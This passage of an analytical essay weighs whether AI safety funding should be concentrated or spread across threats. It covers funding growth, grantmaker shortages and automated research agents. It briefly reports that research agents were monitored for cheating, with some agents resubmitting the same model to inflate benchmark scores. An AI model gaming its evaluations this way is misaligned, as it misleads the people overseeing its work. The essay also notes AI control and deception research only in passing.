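The timing of many threats is unknown. Work done now helps whenever such a threat arrives, but work planned for five years' time may come too late. This is a reason to start early on any threat that might arrive soon, even if it will probably arrive late.

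### When little time is left

Short timelines leave the field less time to learn and to act on what it learns. Suppose the 100 people in the first example have one year instead of three. Putting everyone on a random threat now gives a 10% chance of success, and splitting them equally among five threats gives 4%. If four months of work on all five is enough to identify the main threat half the time, spending the other eight months on the threat that looks most likely gives about 18%.

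Suppose that anyone who changes subject needs six months before doing useful work. With three years available, this delay lowers the staged plan's chance of success from 43% to 40%. With one year, the chance falls from 18% to 5%, half of what it would be if the field picked a threat at random and stayed with it.

The dilution argument is most persuasive when a field expects a crisis within a year, because there isn't time to explore, retrain and then concentrate. But such a short deadline also makes small efforts from earlier years more valuable, because people who already know a subject don't need six months to learn it. Two such people per threat can't replace a large team, though they may shorten the delay for those who join them.

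Having little time has the opposite effect on the number of methods to try. When each month of delay is expensive, Nelson's planner builds prototypes in parallel instead of one after another. So a field with short timelines may have good reason to work on fewer threats but try more methods on each at the same time.

### The case for a wider agenda

The best-known recent call for breadth comes from the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025), he argued that the movement should take on the mission of making the transition to advanced AI go well, and should expand far beyond conventional AI safety. He wanted more work on the welfare of AI systems, the character that developers give them, AI persuasion, the concentration of power among humans, and the governance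 of outer space.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, explains why such different subjects might need attention at once. If AI compresses a century of technological progress into a decade, institutions will face many problems too close together to handle one at a time. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some of these problems can wait until better AI can help. Others can't, because early decisions may be hard to reverse. For example, if the first countries to mine asteroids write the rules for everyone else, later advice may be useless.

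The models above support part of this case. Almost nobody works on some of MacAskill's subjects, so under logarithmic returns the first few people would add a lot. Several of the subjects also lack an agreed description of the problem, which a handful of people can supply. But the models don't support spreading the field evenly over his list. His argument about timing is a reason to start on each subject early, and it is compatible with keeping most people on loss of control.

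One objection is that small efforts take more from the field than their headcount suggests, because each needs an experienced leader. Ten seed efforts of two people each would employ 20 of the 1,100 workers counted in 2025, less than 2%. But if the field has only 100 people capable of leading research, and each effort takes one, the ten efforts would use a tenth of the leaders. If each leader would otherwise have run a group of seven, about the average in Cook and colleagues' survey of biologists, the other 60 people in those groups would lose their supervisor. The objection is weaker when a seed effort is only a few months' reading by one capable newcomer, and strongest for new and poorly defined subjects, where a beginner is likely to get lost.

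Another reply is that token efforts create false assurance. A minister who sees a team with "biosecurity" in its name may assume that the threat is covered, and other donors may fund something else. Announced efforts in AI safety have often been larger than actual ones. The FTX Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, pledged about $160 million at its launch in 2022. Before the exchange collapsed that November, the fund had paid about $19 million to named AI safety recipients, and perhaps $32 million in all. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling superintelligent AI and promised it a fifth of the company's computing power over four years, but disbanded the team ten months later.

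Neither of these was a seed effort, so they show that people can overestimate coverage, but not that small teams usually cause such overestimates. A seed effort could even reduce false assurance by publishing what it hasn't done, because when nobody is working on a threat, there is no one to point out the gap.

### Research directions that grew and faded

In one history of AI safety research, compiled from 323 documented events between 2005 and June 2026, interpretability is the clearest case of a small effort that grew. A keyword search returns about 34 preprints on it in 2020, when researchers published an influential series on the circuits inside neural networks, and more than 650 in 2025. But AI safety as a whole grew slightly faster between 2021 and 2025, and interpretability's share of the field's preprints fell from about a fifth to a sixth. Its early researchers may therefore have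 benefited from the general expansion as much as they caused it.

Work on testing AI models for dangerous capabilities also grew quickly. METR began in 2022 as a project called ARC Evals, and in 2023 the British and American governments set up institutes to test models. The history lists no grants specifically for evaluations before 2024 and about $97 million since, mostly from governments and partly as announced budgets. A small group had shown what such tests could look like before the large sums arrived, though the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 probably did more to interest governments.

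AI control was a larger effort at the start than it appears, because it came from a well-funded team that was free to change its research topic. That team, Redwood Research, received about $32 million from two funders between 2021 and 2023, and had a formal control agenda only by the end of that period.

Training models on people's judgements of their answers began as a safety method and became standard industry practice. Preprints on it rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, but by then few people still regarded it as safety research. If the aim was to get the technique widely used, the early work succeeded, but the growth in preprints no longer measures effort against any threat.

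Other directions shrank. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute turned to agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, in 2013, and moved from technical research to communications and policy in 2024. Agent foundations lost support with its problems still unsolved, because large language models led donors to favour experiments. The Future of Humanity Institute, where Cotton-Barratt wrote his paper on timing, closed in April 2024 after 19 years.

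A research direction that fades can still have been a good small first effort if its results gave researchers reason to work on something else. The history of the field rarely shows whether a direction faded because of its results, fashion or money. It also includes only what its compiler could find, so it leaves out ideas that two people tried for a year and dropped before anyone named them.

Nearly all of these are research agendas, and most address loss of control. They show that small agendas can grow large, but they are weaker evidence that a small effort against a separate threat would also grow. They also took time to grow. Interpretability took about five years to go from a few dozen preprints a year to several hundred, and a seed effort growing at that rate would be too small to meet a threat that arrives in three years.

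## Funding that grows faster than the supply of people

The dilution argument assumes that a field's total effort is roughly fixed. Since 2024, AI safety's budget has grown several times over, but its workforce has grown much more slowly. The field used to lack both money and people, and it may now be short mainly of people.

### The size of the increase

Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

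The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest kept by the small grantmaking platform Manifund, gives estimates for 13 funders as of 1 November. The table combines the five smallest funders and adds totals.

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) | Staff on AI safety (FTE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | 75 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | 3 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | 18 |
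| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | 11 |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | 100 | 12 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | 10 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | 2 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | 1 |
| Five others | 17 | 53 | 8 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 | 140 |

The totals are rough. Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is $58 million higher than the funder's own, because it adds up two public lists of grants that cover a wider range of work. The totals also count some money twice. For example, Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that makes small grants and is one of the five others. Manifund doesn't think such overlaps change the overall picture. The figure for Longview, which advises wealthy donors, comes from a hiring page that Longview has since taken down, and the OpenAI Foundation has not published the grants behind its estimate.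 If we leave out the OpenAI Foundation and halve Longview's figure, the 2026 total is still about $1.5 billion, more than two and a half times the 2025 total.

Commitments also overstate what a field spends in a year, since many grants last several years. If Coefficient Giving's grantees spent each year's commitments evenly over that year and the next, they would have spent about $260 million in 2025 and $675 million in 2026, a 2.6-fold increase instead of a nearly threefold one.

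If earlier trends continued, the workforce has grown by perhaps a quarter over the same year. Dividing Manifund's totals by the estimated headcounts gives about $510,000 per worker in 2025 and $1.3 million in 2026. Neither figure is a good measure of funding per worker, because the table leaves out the salaries that companies and governments pay many of them. But the increase is so large that it would remain even if the estimates were considerably off.

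### What the next dollar is worth

Under logarithmic returns, the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to the money already there. If Coefficient Giving's commitments were the whole budget, a dollar added at $1 billion would be worth about a sixth as much as a dollar added at $168 million. Growing the budget from $168 million to $1 billion would bring about as much benefit as growing it from $28 million to $168 million.

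A sixth is probably too low. Coefficient Giving isn't the only funder, and Manifund's totals imply that a dollar in 2026 is worth about 31% of a dollar in 2025. Returns may also fall less steeply. With the exponent of 0.375 that Open Philanthropy once used for GiveWell, a dollar at $1 billion is worth about half of one at $168 million. A single year also changes less if returns depend on all the money spent so far. Manifund's database tracks $3.5 billion of AI safety funding since 2007, and adding $1 billion to that would lower the value of the next dollar by 22%.

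Growth in funding weakens the case for covering only a few threats under any of these assumptions. By the neglectedness rule, if funding for one threat rises sixfold, the relative value of the next dollar spent on a threat whose funding hasn't changed also rises sixfold. If returns follow S-shaped curves with an efficient scale of $100 million a year (an invented figure), a budget of $168 million should cover two equally important threats and a budget of $1 billion should cover ten.

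Fixed costs have also shrunk relative to funding. A biology trial large enough to detect a 1.42-fold effect costs about $41 million. That would have used up all of Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for technical research, but it is now about 4% of what the same funder expects to commit in a year.

Coefficient Giving has increased its funding for more than one threat at once. Its biosecurity grants, which it counts separately, rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in the first part of 2026. Because its budget was not fixed, it did not have to choose between funding work on engineered pandemics and work on misaligned AI.

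### What the large grants are for

Most of Coefficient Giving's grants above $20 million for reducing global catastrophic risks date from 2026. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that does rigorous alignment research. Of this, $108 million is a base grant, and the remaining $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs.

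Resolution said it wanted a "critical mass" of world-class researchers working closely together across several related research areas. This applies the dilution argument to an organisation. All of those areas concern alignment, and Resolution plans to spread its effort over several approaches to alignment, so this isn't an argument for dropping threat types.

At an assumed $1 million a year per researcher, including computing power, $108 million would support 50 people for about two years. Kenna and Berche estimated the size at which computer science groups stop gaining much from growth, and their largest estimate was 49. A lack of money is therefore unlikely to keep Resolution below critical mass. The condition attached to the other $52 million suggests that its funder was less sure about finding the people.

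Two other large grants went to existing organisations. Redwood Research, which developed the AI control agenda, is to get more than $70 million over two years, compared with about $32 million from two funders between 2021 and 2023. Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, is to get $68 million over three years, more than double what Coefficient Giving gave it in the previous four years. Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity. Much of its work, such as testing what new models can do, is useful whichever threat turns out to matter most.

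The Alignment Project, an international fund led by Britain's AI Security Institute, makes much smaller grants. It has £27 million in total, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced its first 60 awards. Even if those awards used the whole fund, they would average £450,000 each. Resolution's grant is more than four times the size of the entire fund.

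The institute received over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and shortlisted 101. The winners include economists studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, and physicists trying to make the results of training more predictable. Many have university posts, so a few hundred thousand pounds pays for more research than it would at an independent organisation.

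Resolution and the Alignment Project address the same threat type. Fortin and Currie's finding that two smaller grants usually do better than one large one favours the British Alignment Project, while Kenna and Berche's work on links between colleagues favours Resolution. Neither result is strong enough to justify putting all the money into one of them, and the field has enough funding for both.

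### Are grantmakers the bottleneck?

Luke Muehlhauser, who has worked on Coefficient Giving's AI grants for many years, argued in May 2026 that the scarcest people in AI safety are those who decide where the money goes. He expected a new grantmaker there to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. If Coefficient Giving hired one fewer grantmaker, he wrote, that money would usually sit in an account for another year. The organization had just extended its application deadline because too few people had applied.

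His colleague Julian Hazell has estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide seriously evaluate AI safety grants. If they directed all the money Manifund expects for 2026, each would be responsible for $31 million to $62 million. Hazell also reported that Coefficient Giving's technical team tripled its staff over about a year and increased its grants from $40 million to over $140 million, while impact per dollar stayed about the same.

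If that is right, good projects had been held up by a lack of people to read their proposals. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the logarithmic law, which predicts that the value of a dollar would fall by more than two thirds over such an increase. But the team was judging its own grants, and most were too recent to have produced results.

The blogger Scott Alexander found the claim puzzling. He could immediately name five organisations, including METR and the training programme MATS, that he thought could each use another $10 million well. He had helped choose grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recruits people part-time for a month or two to direct millions of dollars. He reasoned that either this work is easy enough for Coefficient Giving to do the same, or it is so hard that the fund does harm and should stop.

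Muehlhauser answered that an organisation he rated highly could still have a funding gap for several reasons. It might want money from other sources to avoid depending on one funder. More money might do some good there, but less than Coefficient Giving requires of its grants. The organisation might have found a new use for money soon after its last grant, when nobody had time to investigate again, or it might still be in the queue. Another reader pointed out that Coefficient Giving had already funded almost all of Alexander's five, most of them within the past year.

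Muehlhauser also distinguished between responding to applications and creating new projects. To create a project, a grantmaker has to identify a gap, design an organisation to fill it and persuade somebody to lead it, which usually takes far more time per dollar than responding to applications. He expected new staff to spend much of their time creating projects.

The two positions are partly compatible. Alexander is probably right that a few part-time evaluators can find good uses for some extra money among known organisations. In its main 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund had twelve part-time recommenders and recommended $63 million across 115 grants, although it had planned for $14 million to $28 million. But Manifund reports that the round led to delays and a backlash from some evaluators, and that the fund publicly withdrew one recommendation a few days after announcing it.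 Muehlhauser's case is stronger for threats that no organisation works on, because giving known organisations more money doesn't help with those.

A smaller funder, grantmaking.ai, offers some evidence that good small projects go unfunded even after someone has evaluated them. It received 581 applications for a $1 million fund. Reviewers endorsed 91, but the money covered only 33. If the reviewers judged well, the other 58 needed money more than further evaluation.

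A shortage of grantmakers can concentrate a field. A grantmaker who can investigate 20 proposals a year can direct $20 million in grants of $1 million or $200 million in grants of $10 million. A busy grantmaker with a large budget will therefore tend to prefer large grants to familiar organisations, whether or not research has a minimum scale. Coefficient Giving has tried to reduce the demands on its grantmakers' time by shortening investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator.

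Coefficient Giving still called staff time its main constraint in September 2026 and said it was hiring aggressively, but by mid-October its careers page listed no open roles. It may have filled them, or it may have had too few experienced managers to supervise more new grantmakers, some of whom come straight from university. Muehlhauser had mentioned this limit in May.

### Founders, managers and senior researchers

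The shortage of people extends beyond grantmakers. Coefficient Giving writes that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that staff at leading AI companies could often do more good by starting their own projects. In September 2026 it launched Project Tailwind to find founders, with grants from $200,000 for a first attempt to $200 million or more for a mature organisation.

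Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of four threats needs at least $100 million a year and 40 experienced research leaders. A field with $200 million and 100 leaders can cover two. If its budget triples to $600 million but the number of leaders rises by only a quarter, to 125, the field has enough money for six threats but enough leaders for only three. An even split across the four would give each threat $150 million, which is more than enough, but only about 31 leaders, which is too few. Anyone who looked only at the budget would wrongly conclude that the field could now cover all four without diluting its effort.

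Generous funding can make the shortage worse by encouraging senior people to leave existing teams and start new ones. Kenna and Berche's results suggest that splitting a group weakens it, but those of Cook and colleagues suggest that two small laboratories publish more than one large one if someone is ready to lead the second. The field therefore gains when a founder leaves routine work in a large team, but it may lose if the old team depended on them.

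Growing an existing organisation avoids the need for a founder but takes up managers' time. BlueDot grew from 6 people to 20 in six months and plans to reach about 50 within a year. At least 14 of the 20 had been there for less than half a year, so most of the people who could train the next 30 are new themselves.

Higher salaries can bring people in. Resolution pays well above what nonprofits and universities usually offer, though it can't match the shares AI companies give their staff. The field gains a researcher when Resolution recruits from those companies or from mathematics departments, but if it recruits from another safety group, any benefit has to come from putting good people in one place. Coefficient Giving is also giving the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman an initial $10 million to set up an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety, a grant it approved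 12 days after their first conversation.

By 1 November, BlueDot had made 95 grants to people moving into AI safety or biosecurity, averaging about $59,000. Its other 1,181 grants averaged about $3,000. These grants are a cheap way to add junior people, but a beginner who gets one in 2026 probably won't be ready to lead a team for several years.

Some money can get around the shortage of people by buying things other than labour. The chipmaker Nvidia has promised computing power that it values at $250 million over five years for British research on the safety of AI agents. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to ask for larger computing budgets. A researcher who runs ten times as many experiments may learn more from each month of work, but somebody still has to choose the experiments and interpret the results.

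### How much a field can absorb

A field's *absorptive capacity* is the amount of new money it can spend in a year without a large fall in quality. In *AI safety philanthropic capital* (2026), Pierre Chuzeville modeled what would happen if donations linked to OpenAI and Anthropic arrived faster than AI safety could use them. He called this a scenario, not a forecast.

In his base case, the money available each year rises from $0.22 billion in 2025 to $6.84 billion in 2028, a 31-fold increase, and then stays roughly level. The amount the field can spend responsibly rises only 4.2-fold by 2028, to $0.92 billion. Unspent money accumulates until capacity catches up in 2033, when the backlog is about $20 billion.

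The starting point looks too low. Coefficient Giving alone reports committing $351 million in 2025 and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, which is more than Chuzeville thought the entire field could use in 2028. Part of the gap may come from definitions, because he counted only what he called strict AI safety, and Coefficient Giving counts multi-year commitments in the year it makes them. Even if all the funders in Manifund's table spread their grants over two years, though, the field would still spend about $1.2 billion in 2026.

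Funders can commit more money than the field can use well, so the comparison doesn't refute the model outright. If grant quality has already begun to fall, the $0.92 billion limit might be about right, and funders might be exceeding it. Nobody will know until the new grantees have had time to produce work.

The forecast of a backlog depends most on how quickly capacity grows. Chuzeville's figures imply that it grows by about 49% a year between 2028 and 2033. If the field can already use $1 billion in 2026 and its capacity grows by 25% a year, roughly the pace of its headcount, reaching $6.84 billion takes almost nine years. At 50% it takes under five years, and at 100%, less than three. Growth over the past two years was faster than any of these rates, but it may have used up good projects that were waiting for money, which can happen only once.

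Funders can increase organisations' capacity to use money by funding them early. Coefficient Giving argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years. It says it is expanding now partly so that its grantees will be ready for a possible wave of new donations.

### Donations from OpenAI and Anthropic

The OpenAI Foundation held about $167 billion at the end of 2025, nearly all of it in OpenAI shares and rights to shares, according to a tax filing that the New York Times obtained in December 2026 (Slashdot, *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion*, 2026). The foundation awarded about $41 million to more than 200 organisations that year, and Manifund counts none of this as AI safety funding. If the foundation gave 1% of its assets to AI safety in a year, it would almost match what all 13 funders expect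 to give in 2026.

So far the OpenAI Foundation has given far less. It lists "AI resilience" as one of its three priority programmes, alongside work on diseases and support for civil society. In June 2026 it was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants, but by 1 November it had not published a list of recipients. The team had three publicly named members, and outsiders could not apply for AI safety funding.

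The OpenAI Foundation's announcements in other areas have been more specific. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes more than $125 million in grants for scientific datasets. *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) names 163 local nonprofits that will share $50 million. The foundation also has a $50 million partnership with the Rockefeller Foundation to improve city services. The OpenAI Foundation can clearly give away large sums, but AI safety has to compete with its other interests.

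Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November. According to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, the company reached a value of $1.5 trillion, and its seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the initial price. Chuzeville had assumed the founders' fortune would be about $78 billion and didn't expect donations to jump until 2028.

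UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reports an estimate by the news site TechCrunch of what Anthropic and its employees might give, not counting the founders' pledge. Anthropic's new Public Benefit Fund has 5% of the company's shares, worth about $80 billion. Employees may have pledged $23 billion, and the company may add $53 billion, since it gives up to three shares for each one an employee donates. These add up to $156 billion. TechCrunch's interviews suggested that much of the employees' money would go to AI safety and to groups associated with effective altruism. The fund's first commitment, though, was $200 million to study how AI affects workers.

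Safety organisations could spend very little of this money today. The founders' pledge is "voluntary, revocable", according to a Fortune headline, and Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, stresses that the value of Anthropic's giving depends on its share price. Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, a Swedish report, notes that the price fell below its initial level within a week. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

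Even a small part of the founders' $112 billion would be a lot for AI safety. If they gave away 5% of it each year and a third of that went to AI safety, the field would receive about $1.9 billion a year, roughly Manifund's total for 2026. Both fractions are guesses.

The collapse of FTX in 2022 showed the risk of expanding a field on money it doesn't yet have. By one participant's account, people left their jobs to start safety projects, and a few months later more people were competing for about the same funding as before. If Anthropic's shares fell sharply after the field had spent a few years hiring, AI safety would be diluted in the old sense, with too little money for the people and projects it had taken on.

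### One large funder or many

Coefficient Giving's share of the money in Manifund's table falls from 72% in 2025 to an expected 54% in 2026. When one organisation supplies more than half the money, its view of which threats matter becomes hard to separate from the field's. That may help the field concentrate its effort, but it is dangerous if the funder is wrong.

Supporters of decentralised funding want to distribute money in several ways. Small, quick grants would let individuals test unusual ideas. Specialists would each control a modest budget in a subject they know well. Larger organisations would get more money as they met agreed milestones. Prizes would pay for results without funders having to predict who will achieve them. Supporters argue that a rapid increase in money otherwise goes to projects that are already popular or have polished proposals.

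Pieces of this system already exist. BlueDot decides on its smallest grants in about five days. Around 40 people working with the Survival and Flourishing Fund can each approve $400,000 to $500,000 in quick grants. The same fund offers a prize for AI companies that inspect one another's security. Resolution's $52 million is a conditional growth grant. Together they let a field start many of the seed efforts that could show which threats deserve more, without one funder having to evaluate every effort.

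Separate funders can also specialise. Macroscopic concentrates on AI misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems, while Astralis works on governance and international cooperation in Europe and Asia. Each funder can know its subject well while the field covers many threats. The dilution argument doesn't account for this if it assumes that a single planner directs the field.

Spreading grantmaking across many funders takes more staff time. Eight of Manifund's 13 funders have three or fewer full-time equivalents working on AI safety. If each investigates the same applicants separately, they use up the time of scarce evaluators, and applicants spend time on proposals that they could have spent on research. Sharing applications reduces this waste. Lightcone Commons, a new platform on which several donors use the same evaluators, already imports applications from three other sources.

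*The funding conversation we left unfinished* describes complaints from 2022 that some applicants were only pretending to care about a cause to get grants. A commenter was more worried about conflicts of interest when donors have money in AI companies. A group that hopes for donations from Anthropic's staff may hesitate to call for a pause in AI development, even if nobody asks it to keep quiet. The commenter suggested that organisations limit the share of their budget that comes from such donors, and that other donors fund work scrutinising the companies.

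Some donor advisers claim that political advocacy is still short of money even though research is not. American law makes this somewhat plausible. Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from Good Ventures, a private foundation, which can't pay for election campaigns and can do little to support lobbying. Individual donors face fewer restrictions, so an extra dollar from them may do more good in advocacy than in research that Coefficient Giving would fund anyway.

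But those who make the claim haven't shown how much lobbying groups spend or how much more they could use. Public First's $80 million is hard to call neglect, although half came from Anthropic and most went to elections. Groups that want stricter limits than Anthropic does may be more neglected. They can turn to donors such as Jaan Tallinn, who provided $34 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round and whose priorities include speed limits and off-switches for AI. Another option is Astralis, which accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees, but its planned $100 million for 2026 is a tenth of Coefficient Giving's.

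## Whether automated research lowers the minimum scale

Funders can't quickly produce experienced researchers, but they can pay for AI agents, which are language models that use tools and do long tasks with little supervision. If agents supply much of the labour, three people might run projects on ten problems at once, and the dilution argument would be much weaker. But somebody still has to pay for computing power, choose the questions and check the results. If computing power or the time of people who can do this work becomes scarce, an effort may need a minimum amount of those resources instead of a minimum number of workers.

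### Research that a program can score

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could reduce ten known faults of language models, including deception, power seeking and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, trained a small model with it for about 30 minutes, received a score on several safety benchmarks and posted the result for the other four to read.

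On all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults, and had up to eight hours to develop each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' best score was also the highest of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck inflated it.

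Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents running for 48 hours cost about $960, less than the $1,200 one researcher earns in eight hours, though the $960 excludes the cost of graphics processors. Thirty further runs that started from a human idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction.

A paper with three authors covered ten faults, some relevant to loss of control and others to misuse, without a specialist to direct the work on each. This was possible because other people had already built benchmarks for those faults. The agents also had to be monitored for cheating, which an AI monitor caught in 39 of 1,601 methods. In most of these cases, agents had resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance.

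### Research that needs judgement

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents questions that no benchmark could score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 for model use, plus credit for graphics processors. The researchers who had written the two unpublished papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would for a leading machine-learning conference.

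The authors rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled all the engineering, including literature reviews, hundreds of experiments and repairs to faulty computing environments. But they tested their best ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave them up within hours and wrote papers about weak negative results. AI reviewers had already pointed out many of the same flaws, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent, so a bigger budget would probably not have helped. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, it used up its budget in just over two days and failed in similar ways.

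Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclosed that some of them were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. Stronger models have come out since, so the result may be out of date. Still, they studied only two papers partly because a proper review takes an expert days, and cheaper agents don't reduce that time.

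### What extra agents add

When a program can score the work, a field with cheap agents must decide how many to assign to each problem. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports running about 100 agents on each of 12 such tasks, including speeding up code, formalising a mathematical proof and exploiting a web browser. When the agents worked independently and only the best result counted, 20 agents achieved between 60% and 94% of the improvement that 100 did. Dividing 100 agents equally among five similar tasks would therefore keep most of the improvement on each.

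Wang and colleagues explain this with a simple model. If the scores of single attempts follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the best of a large number *N* of attempts scores about

*μ* + *σ*√(2 ln *N*).

By this formula, increasing the number of agents from 100 to 10,000 raises the second term by only about 41%. These returns diminish faster than logarithmic ones.

On 8 of the 12 tasks, a team of ten agents that shared notes scored higher on average than the best of ten agents working alone. But ten teams of ten beat a single team of 100 by 8% to 30% on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues compared them, and single teams did worse with 100 members than with 64. This resembles Kenna and Berche's model, in which links between colleagues stop adding much once a group is large enough. Ten agents might count as a critical mass, but a team of ten running a small open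 model cost only about as much as one or two GPT-5.6 Sol agents.

Adding agents also speeds up work much less than proportionally. In *Agensh* (2026), agents tried to rebuild pandoc, a document converter. Eight agents took 90 minutes to pass 30% of the tests and 128 agents took 30 minutes, so sixteen times as many agents were about three times as fast. This implies that speed grew roughly as the number of agents to the power of 0.4, though the measurements were too far apart in time for a precise estimate. That exponent is at the bottom of the range that Open Philanthropy considered possible for human research. After six hours, one agent passed 34% of the tests, 128 agents passed 51% and 1,024 agents passed 55%.

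Returns also diminished in other experiments. *Avalon-M1* (2026) cites tests by Anthropic in which scores on 24-hour tasks rose more and more slowly as teams of Claude Opus 5.5 agents grew from one to 100. *AIRA_2* (2026) fitted a formula that assumes diminishing returns to both agents and time, and found that performance improved smoothly, without jumps at particular sizes. Better organisation helps somewhat. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents with specialised roles and shared results wrote faster code than agents that explored independently and sometimes repeated one another's work.

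For tasks of this kind, cheap agents favour covering many threats. A possible exception is a problem that only a huge group can solve. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had worked for 88 hours to produce a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had not finished checking the 166-page report when Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) wrote *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that month. Their paper cites an outside estimate that the run would have cost a customer between several million and about ten million dollars. But *Avalon-M1* notes that nobody tried the problem with a single agent, so the smallest group that could have solved it is unknown.

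### When people can't keep up with the checking

Gusev and Bernal Neira also found that their agents produced work faster than they could check it. They gave groups of agents a topic, access to papers and software, and an instruction to keep making useful progress. Within weeks, the agents had produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimization theory and physical science, and proposals for experiments in a sixth. The two researchers found no major scientific error in the part they checked, but estimated that a full review would take them months. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists in which 46% of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output.

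He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling their output with AI. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many code changes as in early 2025. The researchers' main estimate of the increase due to AI is smaller, at 1.46 times, and they could not determine its exact size because developers chose when to start using the tools.

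The total number of changes rose 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many changes per reviewer. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84% of changes. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but this measure misses defects that take longer to appear.

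AI safety research could follow the same path, with worse consequences. Customers report broken software, but a flawed safety argument may look fine until somebody relies on it. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that automated alignment research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if the agents doing the research are trying to help. Developers would then be confident in an AI system that was not safe.

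AI can do some of the work of reviewing papers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Points that only the AI reviewers raised were correct 82% of the time. But two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. A second AI reviewer therefore adds less than a second person would, and several may miss the same problems.

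### One threat or five when review is scarce

Suppose that a field's useful output is the number of results it produces or the number it can check, whichever is smaller. It has ten experienced reviewers who each work 20 days a month. Checking a result takes five days. Each threat that the field covers also takes up 20 reviewer-days a month, because somebody has to keep up with the subject. If the field covers *n* threats, it can check

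(200 − 20*n*)/5

results a month. The table uses these invented numbers to compare one threat with five.

| | Checked results, one threat | Checked results, five threats in total |
|---|---|---|
| People produce 15 results | 15 | 15 |
| Agents produce 300 results | 36 | 20 |
| Agents produce 300 results and checking takes one day | 180 | 100 |

Before the agents are introduced, spreading across five threats doesn't reduce the number of checked results, because the reviewers have time to spare. Afterwards, it reduces the number from 36 to 20 a month, because the reviewers spend half their time keeping up with five subjects. With only five reviewers, the field could check 16 results a month on one threat but none if it spread across five, however many agents it ran. There is still a critical mass of reviewers, because each threat needs more than one before it produces any checked results.

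Spreading can be the better choice even if it produces fewer checked results in total. If the benefit on each threat rises with the square root of the number of checked results, 36 results on one threat are worth 6 units, while four results on each of five threats are worth 10 in total. The field should still cover all five threats if it has ten reviewers, but only two or three if it has five. The dilution argument can therefore still hold, even with cheap agents, for a field that has plenty of results but few people able to judge them.

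### Resolution's case for automating theory

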